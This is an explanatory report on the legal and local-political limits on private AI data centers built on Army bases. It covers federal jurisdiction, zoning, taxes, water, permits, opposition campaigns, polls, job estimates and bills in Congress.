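A county can usually block a data center on private land by refusing to rezone the land, but it probably can't block one on an Army base that way, because the federal government decides what to do with its own property. States and localities keep other powers over a private tenant, especially over exhaust, water and taxes. The extent of some of those powers depends on how much authority each state gave up when the Army acquired the land.

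### What kind of federal land it is

Federal land comes under one of four kinds of jurisdiction:

- Exclusive: the state gave up nearly all its authority, and only federal law and a few kinds of state law apply.
- Concurrent: the state and the federal government can both make and enforce laws.
- Partial: the state gave up most of its authority but kept some, such as the power to tax.
- Proprietary: the federal government is simply the owner, and state law applies to private companies there unless it conflicts with federal law.

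One base can include several kinds of jurisdiction, because the Army acquired its land in pieces. News coverage hasn't reported which kind covers the tracts on offer, so a county should ask the Army early. A base's age gives only a hint. Before February 1940, courts presumed that the United States had accepted whatever jurisdiction a state offered. Since then, a federal official has had to accept it formally. Fort McCoy, Fort Bragg and the old Fort Lewis are older than that rule. The other six bases date from 1941 and 1942, so their status depends on what jurisdiction the War Department accepted in writing.

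On land under exclusive federal jurisdiction, state laws in force at the time of the transfer generally continue, but later ones don't apply unless Congress allows them. This could matter in Washington, where campaigners held a day of action in October for a statewide moratorium, according to Common Dreams' *'Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs'* (2026). Courts have long treated the old Fort Lewis, which dates from 1917, as exclusive federal land. If the tract at Joint Base Lewis-McChord is in that part of the base, a moratorium passed by the legislature in 2027 would not bind the Army's tenant unless Congress allowed it.

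The table gives the likely position for each power. Courts have not ruled on a private data center on an Army base, so some of these positions could change.

| Power | On exclusive federal land | Where the state kept its jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and moratoriums | Almost certainly none | Doubtful |
| Building codes | Only through the lease | Probably apply to the tenant |
| Tax on the tenant's interest | Yes, because Congress allows it | Yes |
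| Air and water pollution permits | Yes, under federal environmental law | Yes |
| Rules on selling electricity | Contested | Mostly apply |
| Rights to new water supplies | Probably needed for a commercial tenant | Yes |

Zoning gives a county little power over federal land, even where the state kept its jurisdiction. In 1987 the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. The Court treated the permit as an environmental rule, which limits the damage from an activity. It assumed that federal law would override a state land-use plan, which decides whether the activity is allowed there at all. A county could therefore expect to be able to regulate wastewater from a data center on a base, but not to block the data center through zoning.

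States may also be unable to control electricity sales on military bases. In 1987 a federal appeals court let the Air Force seek competing offers to supply power to Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, even though state law reserved the territory for one utility. The court ruled this way because the base was under exclusive federal jurisdiction. Its decisions bind federal judges in Arkansas, so the case could help a developer at Pine Bluff. But the case concerned power for the base itself, and a judge might treat a private sale to a data center differently.

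Opponents have more leverage over water. Land that the government set aside from the public domain carries an implied right to the water its purpose requires. Tooele's purpose is storing ammunition, which doesn't include running a commercial data center, so a developer who wants a new well there would probably need approval from Utah's state engineer. Neighbors can protest such an application.

### The promise to obey local law

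The Army's January and June terms required tenants to follow state and local law. Doran and colleagues describe the January duty as compliance with "all applicable federal, state, and local laws". The word "applicable" weakens this duty, because if county zoning doesn't apply on land under exclusive federal jurisdiction, a tenant can ignore it and still comply with the lease. Building codes are more likely to bind tenants, because the Army mentioned them specifically.

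Enforcement is also a problem because the duty is part of a contract between the Army and its tenant, so the Army would be the one to act on a breach. A county inspector who suspects bad wiring may have no right to enter the base, and a court might not let the county sue over a lease it didn't sign.

The Army could fix this fairly easily by listing the local laws that the tenant must follow and giving county officials the right to inspect and enforce. It could also return jurisdiction over the leased tract to the state, which a federal statute allows. These steps would not give the county a veto, but they would make the promise to obey local law much easier to enforce.

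### Taxes and other local leverage

Property tax may be the largest benefit a project brings to its neighbors. The leasing statute lets state and local governments tax the tenant's interest. In 1956, the Supreme Court interpreted an earlier version broadly, letting Sarpy County, Nebraska, tax a company on the full value of housing at Offutt Air Force Base. The government held title to the buildings, but the Court allowed the tax because the company's 75-year lease would outlast them. The tenants on the nine bases would own their buildings, so local counties would have an easier case than Sarpy County did.

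States and counties can still give up some of the tax revenue. As of 2025, most of the nine states exempted large data centers from sales tax on their equipment, and counties often negotiate property tax discounts. In Utah, a state agency called the Military Installation Development Authority can take over planning and much of the new property tax in areas it designates, so Tooele County might not control the revenue even if the tenant pays in full.

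Jason Walter, the Tulsa economist, told DefenseScoop that combining a federal landlord with a private company "creates grey areas and potential problems for the local population", and warned that a site could be exempt from local taxes while requiring more infrastructure. Given the statute, the exemption looks less likely than he suggests. His concern about infrastructure is reasonable, because in-kind rent goes to the Army and a county that has to widen a road for construction trucks gets none of it.

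Local governments have more power outside a base than on it. Towns, cities and counties can ban new data centers, stop existing ones from expanding or impose a moratorium, according to the AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a guide to local policy. These measures wouldn't normally apply on the base, but the developer may still need a sewer connection, a water main or a power line across county land. A city utility with little water to spare can often decline to serve a large new customer outside its limits. This gives officials near Fort Bragg and Fort Hood bargaining power, since the water supply for both tracts is uncertain. They would have less say over an interstate gas pipeline, because federal approval overrides local zoning.

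### Courts and public comment

Opponents have already stopped one data center on federal land, at least temporarily. In June 2026 the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management approved the Townsite Data Center on 88.5 acres near Boulder City, Nevada. It would have been the first AI data center on public federal land, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Panel Halts What Would Be First Data Center on Public Lands* (2026).

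An appeals board inside the department suspended the approval on September 1. EconoTimes' *Veterans Group Urges Interior to Pause Data Center Projects on Federal Land* (2026) reports that the bureau had relied on an environmental review for a solar project, and that the board found the challengers would probably win because the two projects were not "substantially the same". A later order let the bureau set aside its approval and reconsider the application, so the project could return with a proper study.

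Opponents of an Army lease can't use that board and would have to sue in federal court, which usually costs more. They would most likely challenge the environmental review. Their case would be stronger if the Army had skipped a study or reused one from a different project than if it had written a short one. Since the Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision, judges have had to defer heavily to agencies on how much to study. A judge who finds a review inadequate can delay a project by sending the study back, but can't order the Army to keep the land empty.

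The National Historic Preservation Act separately requires the Army to consult tribes about places of religious or cultural importance to them before approving a project that could affect those places. The law doesn't require the tribes' consent, so a tribe can often get a project moved or redesigned but usually can't block it.

For most residents, the state's air permit may be the most dependable chance to comment, since the Army can finish a shorter environmental study without asking for comments. A state agency normally has to publish a draft permit for a major power plant and accept comments for at least 30 days. The office of Rep. Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, said in July that a new Trump administration rule could let data centers on bases be built without Clean Air Act permits. If the rule also covered their power plants, residents would lose both the comment period and the permit's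 pollution limits.

### The opponents

Veterans for Public Lands, a nonpartisan group of former service members, started a campaign on November 11 against data centers on federal land. Retired Army Lt. Gen. Jeff Buchanan leads the group (Kime, 2026, *Veterans call for protecting public lands amid data center push*). It wants a pause until officials have procedures for community input, environmental review, water and power needs, and consultation with tribes. The Daily Chronicle's *Military veterans to feds* (2026) also describes the demand as an immediate pause until safeguards are in place.

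Cook mentions the campaign in her article about the nine bases because the Army published its offer shortly afterward. The group addressed its first demand to the Interior Department, which doesn't control Army bases, so the Army could continue even if Interior agreed to everything the veterans asked. Their second demand is more relevant. They want the new Congress to advance a moratorium within its first 100 days, or by about April 13, 2027, which is close to when the Army will probably choose developers.

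A coalition of 115 groups also called in November for a moratorium on data centers on public land, citing legal, environmental and tribal concerns, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A petition on MoveOn, a progressive campaign site, specifically opposes data centers on military land. Its main objection is to the use of AI in war, including "robots with the power to launch nuclear weapons". The Army does want computing for AI-driven weapons systems, but nothing in its offer concerns nuclear launch.

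People who live near Fort Bliss object that the project's drawbacks would fall on them. Ralph Carrasco lives in Montana Vista, a neighborhood outside El Paso that the Army initially identified for the project. He told In These Times that the Army had put the burden on civilian communities "without any real benefit" to them, and had placed the data center far from its own soldiers. Other residents fear higher energy bills and the loss of water in a desert. The Army hasn't settled the power or water plan, so nobody can yet tell whether these fears are justified. Carrasco's complaint about benefits is easier to judge, because the gains the Army lists from the lease (computing, backup power and rent) all go to the Army. El Paso would get mainly taxes and jobs.

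WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) reports that some local leaders near other bases are trying to balance their neighbors' concerns against their community's traditional support for the military. According to the headline, these leaders may be powerless to stop the projects. Their position is awkward because a base is often the largest employer in the area, and the mayor has to work with its commander for years. A mayor could reasonably support the base and still ask why a private investment firm should have the base's land.

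### Polls and ballot measures

Most Americans oppose having a data center near their home, but the share varies between polls. In March 2026, a Gallup survey found that seven in ten opposed building AI data centers in their area, In These Times reports. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found 61 percent opposed to local data centers in a nationally representative survey of 1,320 adult citizens, according to EconoTimes. The survey ran from June 16 to July 19, 2026, though Cook calls it an August poll, probably because the center published it then.

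In an earlier Annenberg survey, which ended in March, 49 percent were opposed. Opposition has almost certainly grown since then, because it rose 12 percentage points between the surveys, and with samples of about 1,300 each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points. The share of people opposed grew by about 24 percent, not the 12 percent that Cook describes.

The Gallup and Annenberg results for March were about 20 points apart, too large a gap to be chance. The polls probably differed because of how the questions were worded or which answers were offered. For instance, people who can say they are unsure may not say they are opposed. The rise in opposition across Annenberg's surveys is therefore better evidence than the exact level in either poll. Annenberg also found the most opposition among people under 30, who often welcome new technology.

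Neither result measures support for the Army's plan. Annenberg asked about local projects, not federal land, and the Gallup finding also concerns local construction. Some people might accept a data center more readily if it kept a base running in a blackout, while others might like it less if it served the military.

In November, voters in 10 states passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centers, according to the magazine In These Times. The magazine cites no source beside the figure, so the exact count is uncertain without election office results. The result is plausible, since each measure needed only a majority and activists usually collect signatures where opposition is strong.

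Those measures would rarely bind a base, where a local ban on construction has the same weakness as zoning. Ending tax breaks or charging data centers more for water would have more effect, because the tenant still has to pay taxes and may depend on the city for water.

### The supporters' case

Supporters mainly argue that the country needs more computing to compete with China, that the Army has unused land, that private companies will pay, that construction will create jobs, and that the plants will make bases stronger.

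Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, made the argument about China most bluntly in late April, when he said that every state has an obligation to allow such data centers and that refusing would "let China win this". Data centers on the nine bases would help the country train and run AI models, but their contribution would be small if each base had a campus with 200 megawatts of computers. The total would be 1.8 gigawatts, less than a fifth of the single campus that SB Energy has proposed in Ohio. The slow progress at Fort Bliss also gives little reason to expect these data centers to open sooner than they would on private land.

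The claim about unused land is partly true. CoStar points out that bases offer large tracts, existing security perimeters and, in many cases, distance from homes, and that most of the sites proposed so far are remote. But land without buildings may have other uses. A WHRO photo shows Sarah Hollister at one of her family's favorite spots, a military recreation area near Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska that is now inside the footprint of a possible data center. On an Army base, empty land may also separate soldiers from explosives or provide a margin for pilot error.

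Private money would pay for construction, which is the clearest advantage for taxpayers. But the leases wouldn't replace public spending on military computing. In May the Defense Department asked Congress for $30 billion to build hyperscale data centers, according to the Office of Rep. Rashida Tlaib's *Rep. Tlaib introduces a bill to ban AI data centers* (2026). Taxpayers would also carry some risk. If a tenant went bankrupt in its tenth year, the Army would be left with turbines and server halls that the tenant had promised to remove. The leases should require a bond or another guarantee large enough to pay for demolition.

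The claim that the projects would make bases stronger has the best support, provided that the power plant works and has fuel. It is also the only one of the five claims that depends on building on or near a base. A company could provide the same jobs and computing by building the data center on private land, but backup power for Fort Bragg has to come from nearby.

### How many jobs

According to Fortune (2026), technology companies say that data centers bring jobs, growth and better internet connections, but more visible harms such as noise and air pollution have so far overshadowed the benefits. A researcher told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that data centers bring little meaningful economic development and "are a bad deal for communities on the local level".

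The Army doesn't appear to have published an estimate of permanent jobs for any of the nine bases. Meta's project in El Paso gives a rough guide. When Meta announced it in October 2025 at a cost of $1.5 billion, it promised about 100 permanent jobs and 1,800 construction workers at the peak. The example campus, with 200 MW of computers, would have about $2.4 billion of buildings at the $12 million per megawatt assumed earlier. At Meta's ratio:

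permanent jobs = 100 × ($2.4 billion ÷ $1.5 billion) = 160

construction jobs at the peak = 1,800 × ($2.4 billion ÷ $1.5 billion) = 2,880

A gas plant might add 30 permanent jobs, for a total of about 190. Nine such campuses would employ about 1,700 people, compared with roughly 50,000 soldiers at Fort Bragg alone. A classified hall would need extra guards and cleared staff, but probably not enough to change these totals much. In a rural place like Lassen County, California, 190 steady jobs would still matter.

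The construction jobs are more numerous but last only a few years. Darrell West, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Defense One that jobs are "one of the best arguments behind data centers" because construction needs electricians, plumbers, welders and pipefitters. He added that nearly all of these workers are in short supply. A project may therefore draw many of its workers from other building sites, which is good for their wages but means it creates fewer new jobs than the number of people it employs. In Lassen County, a peak workforce of 2,880 would equal almost a tenth of the population, and most of the workers would have to come from elsewhere and find housing.

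Taxes could be worth more to a county than the permanent jobs. At an assumed $100,000 each, 190 jobs would pay $19 million a year in wages. A 1 percent property tax on $2.4 billion of buildings would bring in $24 million in the first year, not counting any tax on the computers. A county that gives up the tax to attract the jobs could easily lose more than it gains, especially since the tenant has already committed to a particular base and can't threaten to move to another county.

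### Whether the Army is helping developers avoid local refusal

In These Times charges that the administration and technology companies are using "national security" to "steamroll" opposition. It argues that building on bases makes this easier because limited public access makes protest harder to organize. Developers have a motive to avoid local votes. Opposition had led to the cancellation of 20 proposed data centers by early May, according to a Heatmap News analysis cited in Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026). States are also becoming less predictable. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has ordered a temporary moratorium on new data centers.

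Residents have less say over a data center on an Army base than over one that needs county approval. In May, hundreds of people opposed Project Stratos, a data center in Box Elder County, Utah, that will provide services to the military. The three county commissioners approved it while the crowd chanted "shame", but residents knew who was responsible and can vote against those commissioners. Residents of Tooele County would have no such public vote to attend on a lease at the Army depot there.

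The Army responds that it consults the neighbors. In January it told bidders to describe the "planned local outreach and engagement" they would use to assess local sentiment and any opposition. It isn't clear whether the November request repeats this. Col. Oliver told Defense One that the Army differs from Meta or Google because "we're part of the communities that are there" and will talk to them regularly. The deputy under secretary held a listening session at Fort Bliss with residents, the water and electricity utilities, and Carlyle. West thought this approach was solid, since communities have accepted data centers more readily where companies explained the drawbacks and benefits beforehand.

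The timing weakens the reply because, according to Defense One, the session took place in about late April, roughly a month after the Army had selected Carlyle. Residents could influence how the project would use water but had no part in choosing the site or the developer. The January clause has a similar limit. It calls for bidders to study opposition as a risk to the project but doesn't require them or the Army to change the plan in response, so a bidder could satisfy it by reporting that local opposition was strong and widespread.

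The leases remove the county's power to refuse a project, but there is little evidence that the Army chose its land for that purpose. The Army has its own reasons to want power plants on bases, and nobody seems to have identified a developer that lost a county vote and then moved the same project to a base. To answer the charge, the Army could hold a public meeting at each base before choosing a developer and publish the outreach plan from every winning bid. The eight weeks before the January deadline leave little time for meetings, but the Army could hold them while it judges the bids.

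### What Congress has done

No law yet bars the Army's plan, but members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from extra paperwork to the removal of data centers. In July, Tlaib introduced the *No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would permanently ban large AI data centers on federal land, including military bases, and require the removal of existing ones. The bill had five cosponsors, and its official record lists no action beyond referral to the House Committee on Natural Resources. Tlaib had earlier proposed a similar ban in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. If Congress passed a ban after the Army had signed leases, the government might owe the tenants compensation.

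A broader bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would impose a national moratorium on new AI data centers. Ocasio-Cortez's office lists nine cosponsors for the House version. Fortune (2026) reported that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea when Sanders announced the bill in March. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will expire and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves its chances of a hearing, but President Trump could veto it.

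Lawmakers are more likely to add conditions to the annual defense bills, which Congress nearly always passes in some form. In June the House Appropriations Committee added language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases to a $1.07 trillion defense spending bill, then approved the bill 34 to 27 (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). A Senate defense bill includes a section titled "Mandatory grid impact and infrastructure power requirements for enhanced use leases", according to the tracking site Bill Sponsor. Judging by its title, that section could apply to all nine bases.

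The most detailed proposal came from Rep. John Garamendi, a California Democrat. Garamendi (2026), in *Amendment to H.R. 8800*, would have the Secretary of Defense send Congress a written certification at least 90 days before signing any agreement for a commercial data center. The certification would have to:

- describe the operational military use of the data center and find that it poses no risk to national defense
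- show that the department won't pay for cost overruns
- assess the effects on the base's energy, water and training, including noise and light during night flights
- certify that the military won't reasonably need the land for 50 years
- give the base community a way to tell the contractor about problems

The department would also have to report to Congress every year on outages, water use and other effects of each data center. The House Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Garamendi's amendment has the same date, but it is unclear whether the committee adopted it.

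These conditions would hardly affect a bidder who offers only a power plant, but a purely commercial data center might struggle to show an operational military use. The 50-year test also covers twice the length of the November leases. The proposed annual report would address a "kick out" clause, which would let the government end a lease that harms the base or its neighbors. Residents would welcome this power to end leases, but lenders would dislike it. The Army probably won't sign any of the new leases before about November 2027, so Congress has most of a year to decide on such terms without disrupting an existing deal.
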